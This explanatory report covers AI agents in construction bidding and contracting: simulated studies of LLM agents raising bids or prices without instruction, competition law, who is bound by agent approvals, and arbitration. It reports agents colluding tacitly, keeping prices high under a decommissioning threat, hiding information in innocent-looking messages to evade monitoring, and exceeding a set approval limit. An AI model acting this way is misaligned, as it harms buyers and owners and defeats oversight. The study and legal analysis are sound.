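Proven cases of bid rigging in construction mostly involve people and emails. In 2023, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition regulator, fined ten demolition and asbestos-removal firms more than £60m in total over 19 contracts worth over £150m. The CMA's *Rigged bids, real costs* (2026) explains that the firms used cover bidding, in which a firm submits a bid designed to lose so that the tender looks competitive. One firm sent a rival its own pricing document and told it to "go some 8% to 10% above this". Some winners arranged to compensate the losers, in one instance with more than £500,000, and some firms used false invoices to hide these arrangements.

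Suppliers further down the chain also collude. From 2005 to 2012, firms selling steel water tanks for large buildings met in secret and marked each customer A, B or C to show which supplier would get that customer's orders. The building contractors that bought the tanks paid too much, and could pass the extra cost on to owners.

A group of colluding bidders has to stop its own members from cheating. Imagine three electricians, each with a cost of $0.86m, bidding for a long series of identical packages. If they compete, the price is $0.89m. If they collude, they draw lots for each job and the winner charges $0.92m, the most that the general contractor will pay. Each electrician then averages $20,000 a job, compared with $10,000 under competition. But one that loses the draw can bid just under $0.92m and make almost $60,000 immediately. If the others compete from then on, cheating costs it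 $10,000 on every later job. When each job is worth d times as much to it as the one before, it will keep to the plan if:

$10,000 × d / (1 − d) ≥ $60,000

This requires d to be at least 0.86. With five electricians, each has only $6,000 a job to lose, so d must be at least 0.91.

An agent could help a group of colluding bidders by checking every award for signs of cheating by a member. Most experiments, however, study a less obvious possibility, that agents each learn that high bids are profitable without anyone telling them to collude.

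### Two bidders in a simulated tender

Chan Heo, Moonseo Park and Changbum Ahn of Seoul National University first studied this in construction with Q-learning, an older method in which a program learns by trial and error which actions work best. In their *Potential AI-Driven Algorithmic Collusion and Influential Factors in Construction Bidding* (2024), bidders that aimed for profit gradually bid higher over repeated simulated tenders. Aiming to win as many projects as possible hindered this increase. The result had limited practical importance because such programs need thousands of rounds or more to learn, and a contractor might bid about 100 times a year.

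The three then tried a language model, which needed far fewer rounds. In *Large Language Models in Construction Bidding* (2025), two bidders built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model now several generations old, competed for 150 projects in a row. The lowest bid won. Both bidders knew the estimated cost, and the actual cost differed from it by at most 0.5%. Before each bid, an agent saw its own notes and the last 20 rounds, including its rival's bids.

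Heo and colleagues used two prompts that differed in one sentence. In one, they reminded the agents that lower bids are more likely to win, and in the other, that higher bids bring more profit when they win. They ran each version three times. Average bids were 1.002 to 1.005 times the estimated cost with the first prompt and 1.039 to 1.056 times with the second. On the electrician's $0.86m of work, those mark-ups come to about $2,000 to $4,000 and $34,000 to $48,000. Bids settled within 40 to 50 rounds, which Heo and colleagues think could mean months to a year in a real market.

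The higher bids do not clearly show collusion. A mark-up of 4 or 5% is unremarkable in construction, and it looks high here only because the simulated firms had no overheads and could survive on almost no profit. Both agents also had the same hint to bid high. Heo and colleagues didn't test agents with different prompts against each other, but if they had, the low bidder would probably have won most of the work. Still, the experiment shows how much a single sentence in a prompt can affect bids, and an estimator could easily write that sentence without intending to rig them.

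The agents' notes also do not show whether they colluded. In the notes, the agents discussed raising and lowering bids but never mentioned coordinating with the rival. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of research on trading agents, concludes that reading an agent's written reasoning is not enough to detect collusion. In one study it covers, the model whose reasoning best reflected its behaviour still charged more than the competitive price.

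A better test is to make one agent cut its price and see how the other responds. Tran and Yu (2026) did this in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* by copying a running market, forcing a price cut in the copy and comparing the two markets. Of nine prompted pricing agents, only one, built on GPT-5.2, punished the cut. Most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one. High prices often came from rules of thumb that took little account of the rival.

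If two electricians' agents bid high out of habit, the general contractor can invite a third electrician, who will undercut them without starting a price war. If the agents punish price cuts, the third may soon learn to bid high as well. Tran and Yu also trained small models that earned almost the same profits either way, so a buyer can't tell from prices which behavior it faces.

### More bidders, and different ones

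Real electrical firms differ in size, software and need for work. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such differences stop AI agents from keeping prices high. The agents sold competing products in a simulated retail market. Most used a version of the open-source model DeepSeek-R1, and a smaller set of tests used OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. The table shows how far prices were above or below the competitive level.

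| Sellers | DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient sellers | +22% | +57% |
| One patient, one interested only in immediate profit | +10% | +36% |
| Only one can see the other's past prices | +7% | +42% |
| One larger model, one smaller | +21% | not tested |
| Three patient sellers | +36% | not tested |
| Four patient sellers | +11% | not tested |
| Five patient sellers | +3% | not tested |
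| Two patient sellers told to avoid collusion | not tested | −29% |

Most of the DeepSeek results fit the reasoning about cheating. An impatient seller cares little about future punishment, and a seller that can't see its rival's prices can't punish a cut. Using models of different sizes didn't prevent collusion, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Keppo and colleagues' word "fragility" fits GPT-5-mini less well, because differences between the sellers brought its prices down but still left them at least 36% above the competitive level. A general contractor would be unwise to rely on differences between bidders to prevent collusion, and the DeepSeek results suggest that inviting five bidders is safer than inviting three.

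The instruction to avoid collusion pushed prices down close to cost, so a firm that gives its agent this instruction should also set a minimum price. Many firms would rather leave the instruction out, and outsiders can't easily check whether they have.

Tenders should also be harder to rig than retail markets. A shop that charges slightly more than its rival still makes some sales, but an electrician who bids slightly more gets nothing, so undercutting pays better in a tender. The best contrary evidence, *Algorithmic Collusion and the Minimum Price Markov Game* (Sadoune, Joanis and Lodi, 2024), rests mainly on this idea. It models public tenders in which each bidder chooses either a fair price or a higher, collusive one. The collusive price pays only if everyone chooses it, because a single fair bid takes the contract.

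Sadoune and colleagues report results for five learning methods, none of them a language model. With two equally strong bidders, four of the methods led both bidders to choose the collusive price only 3 to 16% of the time. The fifth, UCB, did so 58% of the time. It explores its options in a fixed order, so two copies make the same choices and reinforce each other. With five bidders of unequal strength, even UCB rarely colluded.

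These results make unplanned collusion in tenders look less likely than the retail experiments suggest. However, the bidders had only two prices to choose from, while Heo's agents could raise their bids a little at a time, which risks less than jumping to a collusive price.

Communication and pressure from superiors may affect collusion more than the market's rules do. *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025) simulated a metals market with five sellers, five buyers and a competitive price of $90. When sellers built on GPT-4.1 could message each other, they tried to coordinate more often and asked for higher prices. Their average sale price was $90.52, compared with $87.71 without messages, though the uncertainty ranges overlap.

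A threat had a larger effect. When the chief executive wrote in a note that the company would decommission any agent that failed to keep healthy margins, the average price rose to $96.26. Warning the agents that an overseer was reading their messages lowered the price to $86.24 when there was no threat, but made almost no difference when there was one. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that the threatened sellers may simply have refused to lower their prices, without coordinating. Either way, a contractor that orders its agent to protect the margin above all else shouldn't expect an instruction about compliance to offset that order.

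Replacing a misbehaving agent may not end collusion. In the experiments for *Sticky Collusion* (2026), the remaining agent still behaved collusively after its partner was replaced, and collusion persisted after the reward that had caused it stopped. Wiping all of the agents' memories ended the collusion, but wiping only some of them often did not. An agent that bids for years from its own notes would pose a similar problem.

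### Bids that move together

Most tests for collusion between algorithms check whether a firm's prices are higher than competition would produce. *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that every firm can pass such a test and a buyer or seller can still lose money because the firms' bids rise and fall together. The paper studies sales, in which the highest bid wins, but the same reasoning applies to a tender.

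Take two bids that can each fall anywhere between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. If they are independent, the lowest is above x only when both are, which has probability (1 − x)². The average lowest bid is the area under that curve:

∫₀¹ (1 − x)² dx = 1/3

If the two bids are always identical, the lower bid averages 1/2, the same as either bid alone. The buyer then pays 50% more than if the bids were independent, although each bidder's own prices are spread exactly as before. A second bidder saves the buyer money only when it bids less than the first.

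Suppose two electricians each quote a price anywhere between $0.86m and $0.92m, and the general contractor takes the lower one. The contractor pays an average of $0.88m if the quotes are independent and $10,000 more if they are identical. An auditor studying only one electrician's quotes would find nothing wrong in either case. A longer record of those quotes doesn't help if the part that the two bids share changes unpredictably from job to job.

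Firms could produce this pattern without communicating, or even knowing about it, if their agents ran on the same model and reacted to a tender in similar ways. Xu and colleagues looked for such similarities in 20 models from 19 developers. They gave each model three prompts, had the resulting 60 agents bid on made-up orders, and removed the part of each bid that the features of the order could explain. The remainders had an average correlation of +0.053 between agents on the same model and +0.0001 between agents on different models.

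A correlation of 0.053 is tiny, since one agent's unexplained variation accounts for only about 0.3% of the other's. If bids follow a bell curve, the saving from having a second bidder is proportional to √(1 − correlation), so this correlation reduces it by 2.7%. On the electrical package, where the saving is $10,000, the reduction is about $270.

The finding also depends on temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. The +0.053 comes from a temperature of 0.3. With the strictest method of removing shared information, that was the only one of five temperatures at which the correlation was clearly above zero, and at 1.0 and higher it vanished. Overall, the correlation fell as temperature rose, as expected if randomness breaks the link.

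In construction, errors in shared estimating software could have a larger effect. Two electricians who use the same software might both price a row of panels that doesn't exist because the software misread a drawing. Both quotes would then be too high, and the general contractor would have no accurate quote to compare them with. Xu and colleagues suggest that regulators count how many independent decision-makers a market has instead of trying to prove a conspiracy. A general contractor could similarly ask bidders who owns them and which estimating service they use, since five quotes from one service may be less useful than three from different ones.

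### What competition law covers

Competition law mostly targets cooperation between firms, and a high price alone does not break the rules on collusion. In the United States, a violation of section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a contract, combination or conspiracy. Rivals commit a crime if they agree to rig bids, but generally not if they only watch each other and charge similar prices. UK law prohibits agreements and concerted practices that restrict competition. In a concerted practice, firms stop short of an agreement but knowingly cooperate instead of facing the uncertainty of competing.

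Sharing plans can be enough to count as collusion. European and British law generally presumes that a firm that receives a rival's future prices and stays in the market takes them into account. If one electrician's agent emails its intended quote to a rival electrician's agent, the rival firm is at risk even if it never replies. Its agent should alert a person, and the firm should object in writing and get legal advice before it bids.

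The CMA's *AI and collusion* (2026) sets out guidance for firms that use AI in pricing. The clearest violation is an agreement between firms that software carries out. In a 2016 case, two online poster sellers had agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon and used pricing software to keep to the deal. The law is least clear on agents that reach high prices on their own. UK law prohibits this only if it amounts to an agreement or concerted practice. But the CMA can open a market investigation and impose remedies without proving that the firms reached an understanding.

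Shared pricing services fall between these two cases. Lawyers call the arrangement hub-and-spoke collusion when rivals pass sensitive information through a common supplier instead of talking to each other. An estimating service for electricians would be in danger if it used one customer's unpublished quotes to recommend a price to another. It would be much safer using published material costs and each customer's own records. (Bid shopping also spreads one electrician's price to another, but the general contractor does it to push prices down.)

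The UK's Competition and Markets Authority tells firms not to let a rival's confidential information influence their prices, even if they never see it. A firm that uses a pricing tool may break the law if it could reasonably expect the tool's recommendations to draw on such information, even if the supplier hasn't said so. The supplier can also be liable. An electrician should therefore ask the supplier in writing where its price data comes from. The same question applies to any platform that holds several bidders' project records.

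The CMA also suggests testing how an agent responds to different prompts and explicitly telling it not to collude. It notes research showing that agents can learn to hide information in innocent-looking messages, so reading the messages won't catch everything. Firms that break the law can be fined up to 10% of annual turnover. Those that come forward may get leniency, which now covers exchanging sensitive information through a shared algorithm.

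The US Justice Department has also acted against shared pricing software. Its settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, targeted the use of competitors' non-public information. Keppo and colleagues present their data-access results as support for this approach. The results from DeepSeek-R1 support it more strongly than those from GPT-5-mini. When one seller lost access to its rival's prices, the price lift fell by two-thirds with DeepSeek-R1 and by about a quarter with GPT-5-mini.

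Inflated changes mainly fall under other laws, because a contractor and an electrician are not rivals on the job. An owner would more naturally sue for fraud or breach of contract. A fraud claim doesn't require a contract between the two parties, so the owner could sue the electrician directly. On American federal projects, a firm that knowingly submits a false claim may owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties.

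### Screening bids

Regulators increasingly use software to search tender records for signs of rigging. Brazil's tool, Cérebro, checks for bidders that take turns winning, unchanging market shares, similar prices, and matching text or file data. The CMA reports that Cérebro and other tools helped Brazil's competition authority build a case in 2025 against 16 companies over engineering contracts worth an estimated $2.2bn. Korea's system collects data from 1,042 public bodies and has helped identify ten cases in eight years. The CMA has built its own tool and tested it with several government departments.

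Such tools produce many false alarms because most tenders are probably honest. Spain's competition authority reports that its models classify at least 90% of cases correctly. Suppose a screen flags 90% of rigged tenders and 10% of honest ones, and that bidders rig 2% of tenders, the share of UK public procurement that the CMA assumes is affected. Out of 1,000 tenders, the screen flags 18 of the 20 rigged ones and 98 of the 980 honest ones. Only about one flag in six is correct, so investigators still need emails, witnesses or other evidence.

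Combining several signs makes collusion easier to detect. The OECD cites Italian data in which the type of tender and the number of bidders predicted collusion poorly by themselves, but much better alongside patterns in subcontracting and location. Subcontracts are worth checking because the winner can use one to reward a firm that agreed to lose.

AI agents may make some signs of collusion less reliable. Two honest bidders that use the same model could submit proposals with similar wording, which a text-matching tool would flag as suspicious. Colluding firms could also use an agent to write a detailed, believable losing bid in minutes.

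Comparing pairs of bidders can reveal bids that move together, which one firm's record cannot show, but honest bidders' bids can move together too. Xu and colleagues examined 24 days of bids from an automated auction on the Ethereum blockchain, in which bidders compete to assemble blocks of transactions. A screen that kept false alarms to 5% of pairs could flag only correlations above a cut-off somewhere between 0.50 and 0.81, and collecting more data did not lower that cut-off. The +0.053 from the language-model experiment would go undetected in such a market. The cut-off may be lower for construction tenders, but they also provide far fewer bids.

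Screens also need data on losing bids, because cover bids are meant to lose. The UK does not collect this data centrally. If every losing bid were published, colluding firms could use the data to catch members that break their agreement. The OECD advises buyers to avoid public bid openings where possible and not to reveal who bid or how many bidders there were. But secrecy makes corruption easier, so a public owner should keep full records and give them to the regulator.

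Most of this work covers public tenders. A private owner that builds one warehouse has too few bids to screen and may never see the electricians' quotes. A large general contractor is better placed because it may have years of quotes from the same electricians. It has a good reason to check them before it sets a fixed price for the owner, since it keeps any saving it finds afterwards. Under a cost-plus contract with a percentage fee, it would earn slightly more by not checking the quotes.

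## Who is bound when an AI agent agrees

An AI agent is not a legal person, so it can't own anything, owe money or be sued. If the general contractor's agent approves $44,000 for the extra lighting in the warehouse's packing area, either the general contractor owes the electrician that money or nobody does.

The general contractor will usually owe it. Cases are harder when an agent agrees to something its principal never wanted. Courts have decided few of these, and none of the well-known decisions comes from construction.

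### Tool or representative

The main American statute is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that every state except New York has adopted, according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has a similar statute of its own. Under Section 14, which Minnesota's version follows (Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), two parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew about or reviewed what they did. Ordinary contract law then determines the terms. A general contractor therefore can't escape a deal just because nobody read it, but it can still argue that there was a mistake.

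The Act's drafters considered an electronic agent a tool, and thought that whoever uses a tool is generally responsible for the results. They had in mind programs that could do only what their programming allowed, such as a carmaker's system for reordering parts. They also foresaw software that could learn and rewrite its own instructions, and expected courts to adapt.

The UN's trade law commission, UNCITRAL (2025), takes the same approach in its 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attributing automated messages, that procedure applies. Otherwise a message is attributed to the person who uses the system to send it, even if the outcome was unexpected. The official guide suggests looking at who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited. The approvals of a general contractor's agent are therefore likely to count as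 the general contractor's even if another company operates the platform. The rules cover changes to a contract as well as its formation, so they would apply to change orders.

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade* describes the Commonwealth's 2025 Model Law on Digital Trade as a way for member states to adopt UNCITRAL's newer texts, including this one.

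Other scholars start from agency law, the rules on when one person can bind another, as when a purchasing manager signs for a firm. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2026) uses it to analyse the problems that AI agents create. Deborah DeMott, who wrote the American Law Institute's standard restatement of agency law, is more sceptical. In a 2026 article reviewed in *A Warning on Agentic AI* (Mik, 2026), she argues that an AI agent can't be a representative in the legal sense, because agency is a consensual relationship between two persons. She still thinks courts could borrow parts of agency law by analogy, including the rule that a principal is treated as knowing what its representative knows.

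Mik doubts they need to. If the agent is a tool, its user is liable anyway. The other party may also see only one entity, as a shopper does when dealing with a website's bot.

The leading recent American case fits the tool view, although it concerns computer hacking law rather than contracts. Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI company whose browser assistant shops on Amazon for its users. In August 2026, a federal appeals court held that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, as Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) explains. The court stressed that it was not creating a legal regime for AI agents, and it left the ruling in place in September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

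### An approval above the limit

Suppose the general contractor sets its agent a limit of $25,000 per change, and the agent approves the electrician's $44,000 anyway.

In agency law, actual authority is what the principal has told its representative it may do, and $44,000 is outside it. The law also recognizes apparent authority, which exists if the principal's own words or conduct gave the other party good reason to believe that the representative could agree. If the general contractor told the electrician to send all changes to the agent and never mentioned a limit, the electrician has a strong case for its $44,000. If the subcontract requires the project manager's signature above $25,000, the electrician knew about the limit and will probably lose.

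Treating the agent as a tool gives the same results. In the first case, the approval is the general contractor's own message, and a private setting in its software is not the electrician's concern. In the second, the approval didn't follow the procedure the two firms had agreed on.

The two approaches differ when an AI agent states its own authority. Suppose the electrician asks whether the general contractor's agent can approve $44,000, and it replies that it can. A human representative generally can't create apparent authority this way, because the other party's belief has to rest on something the principal said or did. But if the agent is treated as a tool, its reply is the general contractor's own statement. It is unclear which view a court would take, so the electrician should ask a person at the general contractor.

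The firms' later conduct can also determine whether the general contractor is bound. If the project manager learns of the approval on Monday and lets the electrician install lights all week, the general contractor has probably ratified the deal, which means accepting it after the fact. An electrician that knows the limit and splits the work into two requests for $22,000 weakens its case. Apparent authority doesn't bind the US government, so a contractor on a federal job has to check that the official behind an approval actually had the power to give it.

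Software can enforce a limit on an AI agent more strictly than a firm can enforce one on an employee. For example, a payment system could reject any approval above $25,000 that lacks a manager's code. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that the way engineers build software already addresses several of agency law's concerns, arguably better than the law controls a human representative.

Referring changes to a manager doesn't solve the problem if the manager has too many to check. Samsami argues that a firm should state how much output its reviewers can check and compare that with how much they will receive. If an agent refers 60 changes a day to one manager and a proper check takes 15 minutes, the manager needs 15 hours a day. A manager who approves them all without checking gives the agent's mistakes the actual authority they lacked.

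### An absurd price

Suppose the electrician's agent can't reach its supplier's price list. To be safe, it quotes a fallback price of $440,000 for the extra lighting, ten times the normal figure, and the general contractor's agent accepts.

Singapore's Court of Appeal decided a similar case about cryptocurrency trades, *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd*, in 2020. Quoine ran a trading platform, and an error in its systems cut off the market data that normally kept orders flowing. B2C2's trading program then had too few orders to calculate a price from, so it used a fallback price that its programmer had set at 10 bitcoin for one ether, about 250 times the market rate. The platform automatically bought ether from B2C2 at that price on behalf of two customers. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

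Quoine argued that the customers had bought by mistake and that B2C2 knew it, but no one at B2C2 knew about the trades when they happened. The majority held that, because the program only followed fixed rules, what mattered was what the programmer knew, from when he wrote the program until the trades took place. He had set the fallback price to protect B2C2, not to exploit buyers he believed would be mistaken, so the trades stood. Jonathan Mance, dissenting, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and would have let Quoine reverse them.

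Under the majority's approach, the general contractor could owe $440,000 if the electrician had chosen its fallback price innocently. American law is more favorable to the general contractor. A court can release a party from a contract because of that party's own serious mistake if the other side had reason to know of it, or if enforcing the deal would be unconscionable. An electrician has good reason to suspect a mistake when somebody agrees to pay ten times the normal price, so the general contractor would probably get out of the deal. It would get no relief if its agent had agreed to $52,000, because that is only a bad bargain.

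The general contractor's case has two weak points. The law of mistake covers false beliefs about facts, and an agent that reads $440,000 correctly but judges it badly may not have made that kind of mistake. A party can also bear the risk of a mistake if it knew it was acting on limited information. The electrician could argue that the general contractor accepted this risk by letting software agree to prices that nobody would check.

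UNCITRAL's model law has an optional rule that avoids the first problem. Under it, the electrician could not rely on the acceptance if the general contractor could not reasonably have expected its agent to accept, and the electrician knew or should have known that the general contractor didn't expect it. The rule might not protect a firm that used a weak model, since simulations have shown that some small models accept loss-making deals.

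It is also unclear how far *Quoine* applies to language models, which don't follow fixed rules. Nobody who worked on one decided in advance what price it would offer for these lights. Gilbert + Tobin's *Agentic commerce* asks whether a court can still attribute an intention to the human user when the agent itself decides the terms, and cites the argument that vague instructions are not enough to support a promise. This argument seems unlikely to free many firms from their deals, because courts generally judge agreement by how a reasonable person would understand the messages. An electrician who receives a clear acceptance therefore doesn't need to know how detailed the prompt was.

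Knowledge is harder to deal with than intention. UNCITRAL's drafters considered guidance based on how a firm designed its system and the circumstances in which the firm used it, but they left the issue to judges. If courts borrowed the agency rule that DeMott describes, they could treat a firm as knowing whatever its agent knew. A general contractor whose agent noticed that the subcontract listed $809,000 instead of the agreed $890,000 could then not claim ignorance. Mik objects that the information in a model's weights is hard to extract, and that it is debatable whether software knows anything. The objection is weaker when the agent recorded the discrepancy in a log, because the other side can ask for the log in court.

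### Extra work without a signed order

Construction contracts often require a signed order before a contractor can charge for extra work. Suppose the general contractor's agent, working from the new lighting layout, messages the electrician's foreman to fit brighter lights in three more bays. Nobody signs an order. The electrician does the work for $12,000, and the general contractor refuses to pay.

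In most American states, the parties' words or conduct can waive a clause that requires signed written orders for extra work. The contract in *Universal Builders, Inc. v. Moon Motor Lodge, Inc.* (1968) had such a clause, but the motel owner's representative asked for extra work, promised to pay for it and was often on site while the builder did some of it. Pennsylvania's highest court held that the builder could recover payment without signed orders because the owner's conduct had waived the requirement.

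One message from an agent would probably not be enough. The electrician's case is much stronger if the agent has already ordered six small extras and the general contractor has paid for each one without a signed order. It is stronger still if daily site photographs showed the new lights going up and nobody objected.

Waiver usually requires a party to give up its right knowingly, and the main doubt is whether the general contractor did. If people at the firm approved the six payments, they knew how it was handling extras. If another agent approved them, perhaps nobody at the firm knew, and the electrician would need the court to treat the agents' knowledge as the firm's.

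The electrician may not need to rely on waiver. Under the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, an email can count as a signed document if the sender adds a name or symbol with the intention of signing. The agent's message might therefore be the signed order that the contract requires, particularly if it ends with the firm's name. According to the drafters' comments on section 14, the necessary intention comes from how people program and use the machine. A firm that doesn't want its agent's messages to count should define a valid order more narrowly, for instance as a particular form signed by a named manager.

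English courts are stricter. In *Rock Advertising Ltd v MWB Business Exchange Centres Ltd* (2018), the UK Supreme Court enforced a clause that made changes invalid unless both parties signed them. The electrician could still argue that it relied on a promise, but an informal promise alone would not be enough. The electrician would also need clear words or conduct showing that the change was valid despite the missing signature.

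### Wrong answers from a firm's agent

An agent can cost its principal money without agreeing to anything. In November 2022, just after his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the discount within 90 days. It also linked to a page with the opposite policy, and the airline refused to pay.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees, because its chatbot had given him wrong information. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said. The tribunal treated the chatbot as part of the website and found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot's answers accurate. It also found that Moffatt had no reason to know that the chatbot was wrong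 and another part of the site was right.

The decision doesn't bind other courts, and it involved a consumer. Suppose the general contractor's agent tells the electrician that it has 21 days to report a claim when the subcontract allows 14. An electrician that reports on day 20 could make an argument like Moffatt's, but a court may find that it should have checked its copy of the subcontract it signed. The electrician would have a better case if the agent had said the general contractor would accept notices for 21 days, because that sounds like a decision to extend the deadline rather than a misreading of the clause.

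### When an error reaches the next contract

An agent's approval can bind a firm under one contract and have no effect under the next one in the chain. If the general contractor's agent validly approves the electrician's $44,000 change but the owner never agreed to it, the $30,000 the general contractor expected to make on the electrical package becomes a $14,000 loss.

To recover the money, the general contractor needs evidence of something the owner said or did. It can argue waiver if the owner's own agent asked for the lights or the owner watched the work and raised no objection. The electrician's dealings with the general contractor don't help, because they don't show what the owner said or did.

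The error can also affect contracts further down the chain. Suppose the electrician's agent receives the approval and orders $18,000 of fixtures from a supplier a minute later. If the approval is invalid because the subcontract required a signature, the electrician still owes the supplier $18,000. When people handled these steps, the purchasing clerk might have asked to see the signed order before buying. A firm that automates both steps should keep that check, or at least delay the order for a day so someone can withdraw the approval.

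### Claims against the software supplier

A firm that has to pay for its agent's error may want to recover the money from the agent's supplier. UNCITRAL's model law doesn't affect such claims, but the supplier's contract usually does. An article in Construction Dimensions (2026) on AI and automated machinery on building sites warns that suppliers' standard terms may limit liability to the subscription fees, exclude indirect losses and disclaim any warranty that the system is fit for safety-critical work.

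If the software costs $12,000 a year and the general contractor has to pay $44,000 for lights that the owner refused, a liability cap of one year's fees leaves the general contractor with at least $32,000 of the loss. The general contractor may recover nothing if the supplier promised only that the software would be available. The supplier can also argue that the general contractor chose the spending limit and decided which approvals a person would check.

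Claims outside the contract face other obstacles. *Acting with AI* (2026) argues that when an agent is purely a tool, the ordinary law on defective products and inadequate warnings should apply. But American product liability law mainly covers injuries and damage to other property, and often excludes purely financial losses like an overpriced change. For cases in which the user and the agent plan together, *Acting with AI* proposes a different test, based on how much control a client has over an independent contractor. Courts have not adopted this distinction between tools and agents that plan with the user.

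Construction Dimensions advises contractors to negotiate liability caps based on what an error could cost the project, not on the subscription fee, and to require software suppliers to carry insurance for technology errors. A large general contractor may be able to get these terms, but a small electrician buying a standard subscription probably can't, and would do better to keep its agent's spending limit low.

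The firm's own insurance may not help much either. General liability policies typically cover injury and property damage, so they would not cover the loss from a badly priced light fitting. Professional and technology policies come closer to covering such a loss, but many exclude debts that a firm took on by contract. According to Construction Dimensions, none of the usual policy forms was drafted specifically for construction AI, and an insurer and its customer could easily disagree about which policy covers a loss.

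All of these claims depend on showing what the agent did and why. Finding out whether it misread a price, exceeded its limit or followed a bad instruction requires its logs. These are often on the supplier's servers, and the supplier may not keep them automatically. A software update could also change the agent before anyone tries to reproduce the error. A firm that discovers a strange approval should therefore save its own records and ask the supplier in writing to keep the logs before arguing about who has to pay.

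## How disputes are decided

Suppose the general contractor refuses to pay the electrician $44,000 for the extra lighting in the warehouse's packing area. The electrician usually can't go straight to court, because most construction contracts set out a series of steps, starting with a conversation between people who know the job and ending with a decision that a court will enforce.

Under the AIA's forms, a claim between the owner and the general contractor first goes to an initial decision maker, usually the architect, who may have to rule on a mistake in their own drawings. Claims under the AIA's subcontract skip this step and go to mediation, in which a neutral person helps the firms settle but can't impose a result. If mediation fails, the contract determines whether the case goes to court or to an arbitrator, a private judge whom the parties choose and pay.

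British and international contracts often provide for an early ruling that binds the firms temporarily, so that payments can be made while work continues. In Britain, either party to most construction contracts has a statutory right to adjudication, a quick decision by an independent person. FIDIC's standard contracts use a dispute board of one or three members for a similar purpose.

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), a non-profit that administers arbitrations, says cases decided on documents alone usually take 60 to 75 days, according to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*.

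| Step | Time allowed or usual length | Is the result binding? |
|---|---|---|
| Negotiation | no fixed limit | once the firms sign a settlement |
| Initial decision (AIA) | 30 days, after which either side may ask for mediation | yes, unless a party takes the dispute further |
| Mediation (AIA) | arbitration waits up to 60 days for it | only if the firms settle |
| Adjudication (Britain) | 28 days, unless extended | until a court or arbitrator decides otherwise |
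| Dispute board (FIDIC) | 84 days | until a settlement or arbitration changes it |
| Arbitration on documents (AAA) | 60–75 days | yes, with few grounds for challenge |
| Court | often more than a year | yes, subject to appeal |

Later steps also tend to cost more. Suppose an arbitration on documents costs each firm $15,000, one with a full hearing costs $40,000, and neither firm can recover its costs. If the electrician has a 60% chance of winning, its claim is worth $26,400 before costs. The electrician can expect to gain $11,400 from the cheaper procedure and to lose $13,600 from the hearing. If the subcontract requires a hearing, the general contractor can refuse to pay, and the electrician probably won't pursue the claim.

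Arbitration users have complained about cost and delay for years. Two construction arbitration lawyers, Albert Bates and Zach Torres-Fowler, blame adversarial tactics, too much lawyering and arbitrators who don't manage cases firmly enough (Law360, 2025). They cite a 2025 survey by Queen Mary University of London in which users of international arbitration welcomed AI if it was explainable, disclosed and supervised. Faster software would address only part of the complaint, because it would not make the two firms less combative.

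### Two disputes over the same lights

The general contractor may also have a dispute with the owner, which should pay it $46,200 for the lights if they were extra work. But the electrician's claim arises under the subcontract, and arbitration depends on consent, so the owner doesn't have to join the electrician's arbitration unless it has agreed to.

If the two cases are decided separately, the general contractor can lose both. The first arbitrator may rely on the drawing marked "storage" and decide that the lights were extra. The second may rely on the specification's broader wording and decide that the original price covered them. The general contractor then pays the electrician $44,000, recovers nothing from the owner and has paid for two arbitrations.

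If each arbitrator has a 60% chance of finding that the lights were extra, and the two decide independently, the chance that the general contractor must pay the electrician for them but can't recover the money from the owner is 0.6 × 0.4, or 24%. The opposite pair of rulings is equally likely but doesn't make up for this loss, because a general contractor that owes the electrician nothing has little to claim from the owner. Real arbitrators would probably agree more often than this because they would see many of the same drawings, but they would apply different contracts and hear different evidence.

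Deciding the owner's dispute with the general contractor first doesn't solve the problem. If the contractor loses, it generally can't use that ruling against the electrician, who had no chance to argue the point.

The AIA's forms let a party combine two arbitrations if both contracts allow it, the cases share substantial questions of law or fact, and their procedures and ways of choosing an arbitrator are similar. The disputes can't be combined this way if the prime contract sends them to arbitration but the subcontract sends them to court. Alternatively, the electrician can agree to wait while the general contractor pursues the owner, and to accept whatever the general contractor recovers for the lights. That saves the cost of one case, but the electrician depends on how well the general contractor argues the claim.

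### An arbitrator that starts from an AI draft

In November 2025, the AAA began offering what it calls the AI arbitrator for construction cases with two parties and no live testimony. The software does much of the reading, analysis and drafting, but a human arbitrator signs every award.

Both parties have to agree to use an AI arbitrator, either in their contract or once a dispute has started. An electrician may have little choice about agreeing in advance, since the general contractor can put the clause in a take-it-or-leave-it subcontract. Quinn Emanuel's *The AI Arbitrator* (2026) raises the possibility that firms will instead start writing clauses that require a human to decide.

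Under the procedure on the American Arbitration Association's *AI Arbitrator* page, each firm in the lighting dispute would submit a statement of its position with its evidence and legal authorities. The software summarises the claims, exhibits and law, and the parties correct any errors. At this stage, the electrician could notice that the software has overlooked the word "storage" on the drawing. The software then produces a timeline and summaries of the case and its main issues, and the parties can comment on these for the arbitrator.

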